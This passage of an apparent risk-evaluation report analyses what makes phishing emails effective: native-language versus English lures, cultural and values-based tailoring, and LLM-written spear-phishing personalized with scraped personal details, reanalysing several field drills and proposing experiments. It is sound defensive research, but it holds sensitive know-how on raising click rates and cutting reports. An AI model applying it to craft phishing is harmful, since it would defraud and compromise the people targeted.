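Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the result of the Melanesian trial, since all the participants were competent in English. Elsewhere comprehension probably matters, but poor comprehension can either help or hurt the attacker. Readers who struggle with English may ignore a phishing email written in English, or they may miss mistakes that would have warned them. Readers who get the email in their own language are more likely to read it, but they are also better able to notice that something is off.

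Spero and colleagues offer three other explanations: weaker emotion in a foreign language, the importance of helping others in Melanesian societies, and a preference for one's own group.

The idea about emotion comes from laboratory research on the foreign-language effect, a tendency to decide differently in a language learned later than in one's native language. People usually prefer a safe option when a choice is described as gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described as losses. For example, they are more likely to choose a medicine over a gamble when told it will save 200,000 of 600,000 people than when told 400,000 of them will die, even though the outcome is identical. In four experiments reported in the original paper, Keysar, Hayakawa and An's *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012), this difference disappeared when people read the choices in a foreign language.

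In another of the team's experiments, students got $15 in real money and could keep each dollar or bet it on a coin toss. A winning bet returned the dollar plus $1.50. Bets returned $1.25 on average, so betting every time was the best way to make money. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using a Foreign Language Helps Decision-Making* reports that students took the bet 54% of the time in their native English and 71% in Spanish. One of the researchers suggested that the students were less afraid of losing in Spanish because a foreign language has less emotional resonance.

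So in this case, people were more willing to act in the foreign language. If emotion explains the difference, an email in the reader's own language should be more effective when emotion favours clicking and less effective when it favours caution. Translation into the reader's language might therefore help an urgent request from a friend but weaken an offer with an obvious risk.

Later work confirmed that the effect exists but not how it arises. *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) combined the experiments from 15 articles and found a reliable effect of language. The effect didn't depend on how well people spoke their second language or how early they had learned it, so it may apply even to fluent bilinguals like the Melanesian staff.

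The type of decision may matter more than fluency. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making*, a review published in 2026, describes the effect as strongest in emotional situations that rely heavily on language and often absent in neutral or mainly numerical tasks. This broadly matches the difference between a plea for help and a parcel notice. But the review also includes a German experiment in which people were more likely to choose healthy food over unhealthy food when the labels were in English, perhaps because the foreign words made the unhealthy food less tempting. By that logic, the Melanesian staff should have found an airline's cheap fares more tempting in their own language, but the trial found no such gain for the company emails.

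A sense of duty fits the trial's results better than emotion in general. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) compared two dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. In one, the decision-maker diverts a runaway trolley; in the other, they push someone off a footbridge into its path. Reading in a foreign language weakened people's emotions in both cases but made them more willing to approve of the killing only in the footbridge case, so weaker emotion couldn't explain the change. They suggest instead that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language, because they learned most of those norms in their native one.

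Giovanni Russello, who led the Melanesian study, gives a similar explanation in PMN News' *Church-linked phishing emails in Pacific languages have high success rates*. He thinks that reading in the local language reminds people of their upbringing and their relations with their elders, including a strong expectation to help others. The researchers loosely translate a concept from the country he studied as "one talk", a duty to help people who share one's language or culture. The language of a request may itself remind readers of that duty, so language match and deep cultural fit are hard to separate there.

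However, the laboratory effects are probably too small to account for the whole gain. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a paper on how people respond to moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found a foreign-language effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim. Even there, the effect was below the usual threshold for a small effect. If that threshold is 0.2 standard deviations, an effect at the threshold would raise a 15% click rate to about 20%, using the standard conversion to odds.

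A wider meta-analysis, *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals*, pooled 63 samples with 6,693 participants who did culturally relevant tasks in one of their languages. The average effect of language was 0.27 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise a 15% rate to about 22%, which is less than the 30%-plus that the church email got.

These conversions are rough, because judging a dilemma differs a lot from reading email at work. Del Maschio, Bellini and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Boundaries of the foreign language effect under conditions of uncertainty* that most of the laboratory experiments told people the outcomes or the odds. People reading an email aren't told the odds that it is fake. Even so, something besides the foreign-language effect probably played a part in Melanesia, most likely trust in the sender.

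That trust could come from believing that someone who writes the reader's language well belongs to their community, or that scammers don't bother to learn it. The participant who assumed a relative or friend had written the email seems to have held the first belief, and many other staff seem to have held the second. In both cases, readers treat the language as evidence about who wrote the email.

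People may also trust a message more when it is in the language they expect from its sender. This would explain why translation helped a church request but not a parcel notice, and why fluent English speakers in the US are wary of emails in their native language. It could also explain a Hong Kong study described in *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making*, in which native Chinese speakers trusted information about a COVID-19 vaccine more in English than in Chinese, and were more willing to get the vaccine after reading about it in English. An attacker targeting people in Hong Kong might therefore get fewer clicks by translating an official notice into Chinese. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on phishing emails, but it explains more of the evidence than any of the other explanations.

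### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of clicks, so a few additions to an ordinary drill could distinguish between them:

| Explanation | What to vary or measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Measure English reading skill before the drill | The gain is large among weak readers and near zero among fluent ones |
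| Emotion | Compare an alarming notice with a neutral one from the same sender | Own language helps the alarming notice, even though nobody asks for help |
| Duty to help | Compare a request for help with a neutral notice from the same sender | Own language helps only the request |
| Membership of the same group | Add a greeting in the recipient's language to an English email | The greeting alone brings much of the gain |
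| Belief that scammers don't use the language | Tell a random half of staff that they do | The gain shrinks in that half |
| Expected language | Use senders who normally write in English and senders who don't | Own language helps with some senders and hurts with others |

The fifth test needs a comparison group because almost any warning about phishing will reduce clicks. The other half of the staff should get an equally long warning that doesn't mention language. Suppose 10% of this half click on English emails and 20% on emails in their own language, while the figures are 9% and 12% in the half warned about language. The gain from using the recipient's own language would have fallen from 10 points to 3. About 7 of the 10 points would then depend on a belief that a short notice can correct, and the organisation would know to address that belief in its training.

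Some results would still have more than one possible explanation. A greeting in the local language might make an otherwise English email look strange, which would hide an effect of group membership. A request for help may stir emotion as well as a sense of duty. The sender test is probably the most useful to run first because it could show that translation sometimes lowers the click rate, which the comprehension explanation doesn't predict for fluent readers.

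How long the effect is likely to last also depends on which explanation is right. The belief that scammers write only in English will fade as people meet counterexamples, which are already plentiful in some languages. In *Japanese-Language Phishing Emails*, Duncan (2026) describes receiving phishing emails in Japanese for at least a year at addresses linked to his blog, although he isn't Japanese, so someone is apparently sending them in bulk without checking who reads the language.

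Figures from a security vendor, reported by SecurityBrief Asia, suggest that Scandinavians can't rely on their languages for protection either. In the second quarter of 2025, 38% of the executives targeted by business email fraud, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier to get a payment, were Danish speakers. Another 42% spoke English, and 19% spoke Swedish or Norwegian. That leaves only 1% for all other languages combined, including German, French and Spanish, so the figures probably reflect the vendor's customers more than fraud worldwide.

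Trust in fellow speakers may last longer than the belief about scammers, because people have good reasons for it that have nothing to do with email. But once a model can write the language well, correct grammar will no longer be evidence that a message came from a neighbour, and readers may learn to look for something else. The duty to help would change more slowly, and a foreign language will remain just as hard to read. The gain measured in Melanesia could therefore shrink a good deal but not disappear. An evaluator who uses it to estimate risk should state when it was measured and repeat the trial once such emails have become common there.

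## Testing the effect of cultural fit

The Melanesian trial changed the language of the church email but mentioned the church in both versions, so it can't show how much mentioning the church added. Measuring cultural fit requires sending everyone the message in the same language and changing only the cultural content.

### Surface and deep fit

Health communication researchers also distinguish surface tailoring from deep tailoring. In *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication*, Huang and Shen (2016) count features such as language, diet and risk statistics as surface tailoring. Deep tailoring draws on the group's values, norms and religious beliefs.

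For example, a surface version of a hospital's notice asking staff to book a flu vaccination might show a nurse from the reader's ethnic group. A deep version, for readers who put family duties first, might present the vaccination as a way to protect their elderly parents rather than themselves.

Huang and Shen's surface category includes language, so some of what they measure as surface tailoring is language match. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of culture alone has to remove language from the category.

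*Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages* (2024), a review of 63 US health studies, also separates language from communication style, such as how directly a writer states a request. Someone writing an email in Japanese can ask for the same favour bluntly or after an apology. Style is visible on the surface but depends on beliefs about rank and obligation, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

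### Changing the culture and nothing else

To isolate cultural fit, the two versions should have the same language, sender, request, link and sending time, and roughly the same length. This is harder for deep fit than for surface fit, because giving people a new reason to do something easily turns into a new request. For example, if the family version of the vaccination notice also invites staff to bring their parents, the comparison no longer measures the effect of culture alone.

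A version written for one culture may also simply be the better message. Suppose 6% of staff in one country click on the notice about their own health and 9% on the notice about their parents. That looks like a gain from cultural fit. But if staff in a second country, where family duty matters less, also click at 6% and 9%, the family version just works better on everybody. If the second country's rates are 6% and 5%, the evidence for cultural fit is much stronger:

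Effect of cultural fit = (9 − 6) − (5 − 6) = 4 percentage points

An attacker interested only in the first country gains 3 points in either case. The cases differ in what tailoring adds, because in the first case one untailored message would do equally well everywhere. Running the test in two countries that share a working language, such as Spain and Mexico, keeps translation from affecting the result.

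Before the trial, a panel of native readers from each country, none of whom will receive the emails, should rate how strongly each version appeals to family duty and how natural, urgent, clear and polite it is. Only the ratings for family duty should differ much between versions. If the panel also finds the family version much more urgent, the evaluator needs to rewrite it. If the panel sees no difference in family duty, equal click rates in the trial show only that the writer failed to produce a culturally fitted message.

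People of different ages, regions and companies disagree about what sounds normal, so judging cultural fit takes more than one native speaker. A few panel members should come from the organisation itself, because staff at a start-up where everyone uses first names may find their own country's standard business etiquette odd.

### An experiment with Japanese work emails

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested whether AI can do this kind of adaptation with little effort, using ordinary, honest emails. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional messages from a subordinate to a supervisor. In them, the subordinate asked for a two-day extension, declined an event outside working hours, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for sending incorrect data, and thanked the supervisor for an approved proposal.

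GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese under three sets of instructions. The first was only to translate. The second was to use a suitably respectful tone for an American subordinate writing to a Japanese supervisor. The third added guidance on Japanese business etiquette, including forms of address, standard opening and closing phrases, and the preference for indirectness. The language, sender and purpose were the same in all three versions.

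A native Japanese speaker trained in a standard coding scheme then marked how each translation handled politeness and directness. With the plain instruction, the model kept the American first names and added a polite suffix. When told about the audience, it switched to family names, and when given the etiquette guidance, it used the supervisor's job title. Apologies and thanks became stronger, and the model dropped the American habit of thanking someone in advance for agreeing. But the emails did not become consistently less direct, even when the guidance described Japanese communication as indirect.

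In at least one email, the adaptation also changed the content. The American writer needed an extension because a colleague's dashboard was out of date. The version with etiquette guidance added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". This may be good manners in Japanese, but it has the sender admit a mistake that the original didn't mention. In a phishing drill, such a change could affect clicks by making the story more believable, so the panel should check the facts in each version as well as its tone.

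Tenzer and colleagues next recruited 50 native Japanese speakers online, who each rated all 15 translations in random order. Three questions asked whether the politeness, directness and formality were appropriate, and five asked about willingness to do what the email wanted. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Instruction to the model | Appropriateness | Intention to comply |
|---|---|---|
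| Plain translation | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience named | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette guidance | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both adapted versions were clearly more appropriate than the plain one. Only the etiquette guidance produced a statistically clear increase in intention to comply, of 0.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.41). The smaller gain from naming the audience could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two adapted versions.

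Low-effort cultural adaptation seems to help honest requests a little. The plain translations already scored well above the middle of the scale. About two-thirds of the gain in appropriateness came from the second instruction, which requires no knowledge of Japan to write. The etiquette guidance took more expertise, and two native speakers who specialise in Japanese business communication checked the prompts. Tenzer and colleagues expect the short instruction to work less well for cultures that are poorly represented in a model's training data, so adaptation may take the most effort for the cultures an attacker knows least about.

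Each participant saw three versions of every email, which probably made the differences easier to notice than they would be in an inbox, where a recipient sees only one. It is also unclear what "intention to comply" means for a thank-you note, which doesn't ask for anything. Participants also didn't have to wonder whether the sender was genuine. In phishing, correct etiquette could matter more if readers take it as a sign that a colleague wrote the email, or less if they barely read the email before clicking.

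GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, and a newer model may adapt its translations to the culture without being asked. An evaluator who repeated the experiment with such a model could find no difference between the three instructions because all three emails fit the culture well. The evaluator should include a fixed, literal translation as the baseline to avoid wrongly concluding that cultural fit has no effect.

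### What larger reviews of persuasion found

No comparable experiment has measured clicks on phishing emails, so the best available estimates come from reviews of research on health messages and advertising. Most of these reviews report a correlation, r, between which version people received and how much it persuaded them. If r is zero, both versions worked equally well.

Huang and Shen combined 58 comparisons from 36 articles, with 30,006 participants. Culturally tailored messages about cancer were more persuasive, with an average r of .12, and deep tailoring had a significantly stronger effect than surface tailoring. This is a reason to test deep tailoring first, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that gives both kinds to the same population, because the studies that used deep tailoring may also have differed in their audiences or in how carefully their materials were prepared.

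Advertising researchers have mostly tested appeals to values, especially individualism and collectivism, meaning how far a society puts personal goals before those of the group. *The effectiveness of adapting advertising appeals to cultural values* (Janssen, 2019) summarises a 2009 meta-analysis by Hornikx and O'Keefe, which found that adapted ads were better liked and more persuasive. *Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable* (2023), an update covering 25 years of experiments, concludes that adapting an ad helps on average, but an advertiser can't count on it helping in a particular case.

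Cultural fit doesn't seem to help in Western Europe. Janssen and Hornikx (2019) found no effect on Dutch participants, even when participants had to think actively about the ad before judging it. In *The potential effect of cultural priming*, Hornikx first showed people images expressing individualism or collectivism and still found no effect. European countries differ on individualism and collectivism in surveys of values, so a gap between two countries' scores isn't enough to predict that their people will respond to different messages.

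*The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) compares appeals to emotion with appeals to facts across 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 people in total. In the more collectivist countries, emotional appeals were more persuasive by 0.19 standard deviations. In the more individualist ones, the two were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in favour of facts.

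This suggests that emotional appeals are worth testing in collectivist countries, but it gives an attacker little reason to tailor, because sending the emotional message everywhere would get the full benefit in collectivist countries and lose almost nothing in the others. "More collectivist" here means a score of about 54 on a 100-point scale of individualism, which is low only relative to the other countries, since most of the studies came from the United States and other English-speaking countries. Countries also differ in many ways besides individualism, so Ng and colleagues don't claim that individualism causes the difference.

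Two broader meta-analyses show how the effect of cultural tailoring compares with that of other kinds. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) combined 57 studies of tailored print materials, such as leaflets adapted to a reader's habits or beliefs about health. Across 58,454 participants, the average effect on health behaviour was r = .074.

Motivational matching, which means fitting a message to people's goals, needs or values, had a larger effect. For example, a recruiter might tell ambitious volunteers about networking and altruistic ones about the benefits to society. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments with 206,482 participants and found an average r of .20. Deep cultural fit is partly a form of motivational matching, but the attacker usually has to guess a person's values from their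 nationality or ethnic group. In studies that inferred motivations indirectly like this, the average r was .14.

The measured advantage again depended on the comparison message. Matched messages had an advantage of .30 over messages that conflicted with the reader's values, but only .17 over generic ones. An evaluator who compares a culturally fitted email with one that conflicts with its readers' values will therefore overestimate how much cultural fit improves on a generic email.

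### What counts as culturally tailored

Studies use the label "culturally tailored" for very different messages. *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages* reserves "tailoring" for messages adapted to an individual and uses "targeting" for those adapted to a group. About 86% of the 63 studies it reviewed were presented as cultural tailoring, but the reviewers classified only 25% as tailoring and another 31% as a combination of tailoring and targeting. Most of the rest gave everyone in an ethnic group the same material.

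This isn't necessarily a problem for phishing, because an attacker who writes one version per country is also targeting a group. But it means there is little research on fitting a message to an individual's relationship with their culture, which an AI model could attempt for every recipient.

A bigger problem is that the studies changed many things at once. Three-quarters used surface design features such as pictures of people from the reader's group, 40% adapted the language, and just over a quarter addressed cultural values. One diabetes programme for Korean Americans in New York combined Korean-speaking health workers, photos of Korean food, and discussion of family expectations about eating, so its results can't show which of these helped. Only one of the 63 studies defined culture directly, and many used race or ethnicity as a stand-in.

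### From a correlation to a click rate

An r of .12 is hard to picture. Converting it into a change in compliance takes three steps.

First, turn the correlation into a difference in standard deviations, d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.24 / √(1 − 0.0144) ≈ 0.242

Second, turn d into an odds ratio. The standard conversion multiplies it by π/√3, about 1.814, to get the natural logarithm of the odds ratio:

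ln(OR) = 0.242 × 1.814 ≈ 0.438, so OR ≈ 1.55

The third step is to apply the odds ratio to a baseline. If 5% of people comply with the generic message, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. Multiplying by 1.55 gives odds of 0.0816, which convert to a compliance rate of 0.0816/1.0816, or about 7.5%. If 20% comply, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.3875, which is a compliance rate of about 28%.

The same steps for the other averages give:

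| Kind of tailoring | r | Odds ratio | From 5% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tailoring of health materials | .074 | 1.31 | 6.4% | 24.7% |
| Cultural tailoring of cancer messages | .12 | 1.55 | 7.5% | 27.9% |
| Motivational matching | .20 | 2.10 | 9.9% | 34.4% |

The formulas assume that the two groups are the same size and that people's inclination to comply follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with the same spread in both groups. A person complies when their inclination passes a threshold, and tailoring shifts the whole curve. The conversion also assumes that an effect found with cancer messages would be just as large for email. These simplifications are reasonable for a rough estimate.

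Nobody has shown that effects on attitudes carry over to clicks, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found similar average effects on attitudes (.21) and on behaviour that researchers observed (.18), which offers some support. But the average effect on self-reported behaviour was only .08, and only 346 of the 5,251 results measured observed behaviour. In the petition experiments described earlier, effects on attitudes did not predict effects on whether people signed.

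Even if the average carries over, a single trial could turn out very differently. For observed behaviour, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval of −.26 to .56, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. With a baseline of 5%, that corresponds to about 2% to 37%. The 7.5% figure is useful for deciding how large a trial to run, but it would be a mistake to report it as the expected effect of a particular email.

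The Japanese experiment's average gain of 0.23 points in intention to comply is about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the 0.242 above. The match may be a coincidence. The standard deviation here is for readers' averages over five emails, which tends to make the effect look larger than it would for a single email.

### How cultural tailoring fails

Tailoring to a group fails when the writer relies on a stereotype. Suppose the generic vaccination notice gets 6% of staff to click. The version about elderly parents gets 8% of those who feel strongly about family duty, but only 3% of the others, who find it presumptuous. If s is the share of staff who feel strongly about it, the average change in percentage points is:

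s × 2 − (1 − s) × 3

The tailored version does better overall only if more than 60% of the group share the value it appeals to. It gains half a point if 70% share the value and loses half a point if 50% do. A writer who assumes that everyone in the group feels the same would expect a gain of 2 points. Surveying each person's values well before the drill would let an evaluator see both the gain among people who share the value and the loss among those who don't, which an overall average can hide.

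Sensible assumptions about a culture can also be wrong. *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages* cites a study by Liu and Lapinski in which people who prefer communication that leaves much of the meaning to context responded more to explicit messages about social norms than to implicit ones. Given that preference, a writer might have expected hints to work better.

A message can appeal to the right values and still use the wrong register, or level of formality, for the relationship. The plain Japanese translations, which used first names, were too casual for a supervisor. A model can also be too formal, for example by addressing a colleague of ten years with the honorifics due to a company president. Native readers will often catch these errors if the evaluator tells them who is supposed to be writing to whom, but not if they are asked only whether the Japanese is correct.

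Cultural detail can also arouse suspicion. A parcel company that mentions the reader's religious holiday may seem to know too much, and a foreign manager who writes like a local may seem like an impostor. Measuring only clicks can miss this. If tailoring an email raises clicks from 6% to 7% but also raises reports to the security team from 8% to 15%, the attacker gets one more click per hundred emails but seven more reports, which could end the campaign sooner.

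## Testing the effect of personal details found and written up by AI

Cultural tailoring relies on guesses about what a group cares about, while personalization uses details about one person. Personalization can therefore be more precise, but the details can also be plainly wrong. An AI system that personalizes phishing emails has to find details about the right person, choose a lure that suits that person, and work the details into the text. A drill measures these three steps together unless the evaluator separates them.

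### The experiment at TU Braunschweig

The main field test is the drill that Czybik and colleagues ran at TU Braunschweig in Germany, described earlier. The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741. They found nothing to personalize with for the other 3,731, so half of those people got a generic email written by a human and half got one written by GPT-4o.

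The researchers randomly chose 100 of the 4,010 people to get emails that a human would personalize. They sorted the rest into three groups of about 1,300 by the length of the profile the AI had compiled, and randomly chose 200 people in each group to get the generic emails. The remaining 3,310 got emails that AI had personalized. Like the AI, the human writer could look at five web pages per person and used the same invented senders.

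The published click rates were 10.0% for emails personalized by AI, 24.2% for emails personalized by a human, 3.7% for the generic AI email and 4.1% for the generic human one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost triples the click rate.

The human's lead over the AI is too large to be explained by chance, even though only 99 of the human's emails arrived. The human's click rate was 2.3 times the AI's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 3.4. (This interval and the others for this drill are calculated from the published counts.) But one senior researcher wrote all 100 emails, and another writer might have done better or worse.

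The AI was also weak by current standards. The researchers used small open models on their own hardware to protect privacy and because a cautious attacker might do the same. ChatGPT compiled better profiles when they tried it on a few volunteers. They reasonably treat the AI's click rate as a lower bound. They also treat the human's 24.2% as an upper bound for better models. That is harder to justify, because a model could well write better emails than one person with seven minutes per target.

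### Comparing people who could have received either email

The 10.0% click rate is clicks divided by emails sent, and the rate per delivered email is 10.4%. The paper's exact ratio of 2.74 appears to include the human's emails, since it matches the click rate of all personalized emails divided by that of all generic ones. Without the human's emails, the ratio is 2.6.

A more serious problem is that 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without public information, who could never have received a personalized one. The results look different when the two populations are separated:

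| Recipients and email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With public information: personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| With public information: personalized by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 16.9–33.5% |
| With public information: generic, AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 4.4–10.5% |
| With public information: generic, human | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 3.0–8.1% |
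| No public information: generic, AI | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% | 2.4–4.2% |
| No public information: generic, human | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% | 3.1–5.0% |

People with public information were about twice as likely as those without it to click on the generic AI email. They may use their university email more, and some addresses that appear nowhere online may belong to people who rarely check them. Whatever the reason, the headline comparison counts this difference as an effect of personalization.

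Among people with public information, the AI-personalized emails got 1.5 times as many clicks per delivered email as the generic AI email (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.4) and 2.1 times as many as the generic human one (1.2 to 3.5). With the two generic emails pooled, the ratio is 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5), a difference of about 4.5 percentage points in click rate. AI personalization probably raised the click rate, but the best estimate is a factor of 1.5 to 2 rather than nearly 3.

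The same correction widens the lead of the human's emails over the AI's. The human's personalized emails got about 4.9 times the click rate of the generic human email (2.6 to 9.1), so personalization can raise click rates far more than it did in these models' emails.

The gain is smaller for an attacker who wants to reach the whole staff, because only 52% of employees could get a personalized email. If those employees got personalized emails and everyone else got the generic AI email, recipients would click about 6.9% of delivered emails, which is about 1.4 times the 5.1% they would click if everyone got the generic AI email.

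### Different lures in different groups

Even the corrected ratio doesn't isolate the effect of personal facts, because the emails also used different lures. The personalized ones were mostly about academic life, such as conference invitations, requests to collaborate and seminar announcements. The generic AI email invited staff to a survey about the university's internal communication. The generic human email told them to change their password for a file-sharing service, much like the emails in earlier drills at the university.

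A conference invitation might get more clicks than a password reminder even if it contains no facts about the reader. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues described earlier, changing the lure and apparent sender changed the click rate by a factor of 4.6, far more than AI personalization did in Braunschweig. Click rates for generic emails also vary in the university's own records. In 2024, 5.3% of academic staff clicked on one password email, and 7.0% of non-academic staff clicked on another.

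The emails also differed in language. The generic AI email contained both English and the local language, while the AI wrote each personalized email in only one of them, taking the recipient's likely preference into account. Some of the gain could therefore come from matching the recipient's language, or from a shorter email that didn't repeat its text in a second language.

Despite these differences, the drill is a fair test of the whole method against two particular generic emails, because an attacker who personalizes emails will naturally choose lures to suit each person. But it can't show how much the personal facts contributed.

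### Why the longest profiles brought the fewest clicks

Czybik and colleagues expected more public information to make the emails more convincing. Instead, people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others:

| Length of profile | Personalized by AI | Generic, AI and human combined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
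| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

The drop in the first column is far too large to be due to chance. People with long profiles clicked on the generic emails exactly as often as people with short ones, so there is no sign that they are more careful in general. But 10 clicks per group is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The researchers think this happened because the AI handled long profiles badly. It stuck closely to the facts when it had only a few, but when it had many, it paraphrased, left out details and drifted off the subject, which made the emails vaguer. They support this by measuring how many words the web pages, profiles and emails had in common.

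Those measurements fit the explanation only partly. The similarity between the source material and the profile fell from 0.40 for short profiles to 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones. The larger drop was between short and medium profiles, where the click rate barely changed. The share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was nearly constant, at 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones, and 17% of a long profile can be more words than 18% of a short one.

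Another possibility, so far untested, is that people with long profiles are different. At a university, many are probably senior academics, who already get many invitations to conferences they have never heard of and have learned to ignore them. That habit wouldn't apply to a password reminder or a staff survey, which would explain why they responded normally to generic emails.

An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations by testing only people with long profiles. The AI would get the whole profile for a random half of them and three facts for the other half. If the messages based on three facts get more clicks, the AI had too much material to use well, and a better model may fix that. If both halves click equally rarely, the cause is more likely to be the people or the lure.

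As a defence, BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work, recommends making personal information online harder to link to an individual. Removing the link between an email address and its owner should help, because the AI would have no personal details to use. But if the researchers' explanation is right, shortening a long profile could make the emails more convincing.

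### A shared email that did as well as personal ones

Heiding and colleagues got much higher click rates than the Braunschweig drill, partly because of who took part. Their 101 participants were volunteers, recruited mainly around universities, who had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. Nobody had warned them about phishing. They had also told the researchers their affiliation and field, which made it easier for the AI to find the right person. The results are two years old. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues) first reported them in November 2024.

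The fully automated AI emails did about as well as the human experts' emails and got far more clicks than the control emails. Of the people sent AI emails, 14 of 26 clicked, compared with 3 of 26 in the control group, a difference of 42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 61 points).

The control was a single text adapted from real spam. It advertised a research workshop that cost money, and the researchers toned it down until ordinary mail programs stopped blocking it. It had almost no personal content, but it also differed from the AI emails in its topic, its writing and its request for payment. The 42-point gap therefore measures how much better AI spear phishing does than ordinary spam, not how much of that comes from personal facts. A better generic email would have made the gap smaller.

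The "human expert" group is more useful for that question, although its name is misleading. The experts wrote one email about a research project broad enough to interest almost any student or academic, and changed only the recipient's name rather than researching each person. The AI emails drew on each person's projects and interests. So the experts' email was close to the best single message a bulk attacker could send to this audience, and the AI's extra facts didn't improve on it.

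With groups this small, that is weak evidence of no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI and expert emails runs from about −26 to +26 percentage points. A formatting mistake adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered a large block of text instead of a few words, and 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended. This difference could be chance, but if the mistake brought extra clicks, the experts' email was weaker than it looked, and the AI's personal facts may have helped.

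When asked afterwards, about 40% of respondents in the two AI groups (with and without human help) said personalization made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. People clearly noticed the details, but they may cite them as a reason to trust an email they would have clicked on anyway. That would explain why the AI emails got no more clicks overall.

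Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to do worse with a more varied audience, which seems right. One research project can appeal to two dozen people at universities, but none will appeal to all of a hospital's surgeons, cleaners and accountants. Personalization should help most where recipients have least in common, so an evaluator should describe how varied the staff are.

### Adding details one level at a time

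Both experiments compare personalized emails with unpersonalized ones. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied how much information the AI had about each participant. They asked 180 US workers for their workplace, job title and duties, the first name of a coworker and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it, so the results are stated intentions rather than clicks.

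| What the AI knew | Convincingness, 0–100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Francia and colleagues estimate that each level raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28% (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). The share who would open the link rose less, by about 10% per level.

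The odds ratio between the lowest and highest levels is 2.29 in the statistical model but only about 1.6 from the raw percentages. The model estimates how the odds change for a given person. The raw percentages average over everyone, including people who would open almost anything and people who would open almost nothing, and this makes the ratio smaller. The raw percentages are better for estimating how many people in an organisation would respond.

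Only the highest level was clearly better than the lowest, which suggests that mentioning the coworker and project accounted for most of the effect. In 300 of the 358 emails at that level, a named sender mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open 47.3% of those. The published percentages imply that they said they would open only about 12 of the other 58, or 21%, which is a lower rate than at the lowest level. One well-chosen fact may matter more than the number of facts, but GPT-4o chose the sender in each email, so this isn't a randomized comparison.

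More detail also made people less likely to report the emails. Participants would have reported about 25% of the emails with the least detail and 16% of those with the most. If that happens in real inboxes, personalization could both get an attacker more clicks and delay the first warning to everyone else.

### When the details are wrong

Francia and colleagues also asked participants what had made their highest- and lowest-rated emails convincing or unconvincing. A third of the 329 comments about personal relevance were negative. One participant who doesn't write lesson plans received an email about them. Another's email mentioned an events team that their employer doesn't have. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so the model probably introduced errors like these by guessing at missing details.

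An email can also get the personal details right but use a channel the recipient wouldn't expect. The information a model finds may identify someone's coworker without showing how the two normally communicate. Of 62 comments about the means of communication, 58 were negative. Some participants said that a coworker would have phoned, or that they would look for a document in Microsoft Teams rather than follow an emailed link.

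Donation experiments give a more direct estimate of the harm from incorrect personal details. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), AI appeals with false personalization did worse than generic appeals in both studies, while correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one.

The overall effect of personalization therefore depends on how often the AI gets the facts right. Let a be the share of emails with correct details, and let r and w be the click rates for emails with right and wrong details:

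Overall click rate = a × r + (1 − a) × w

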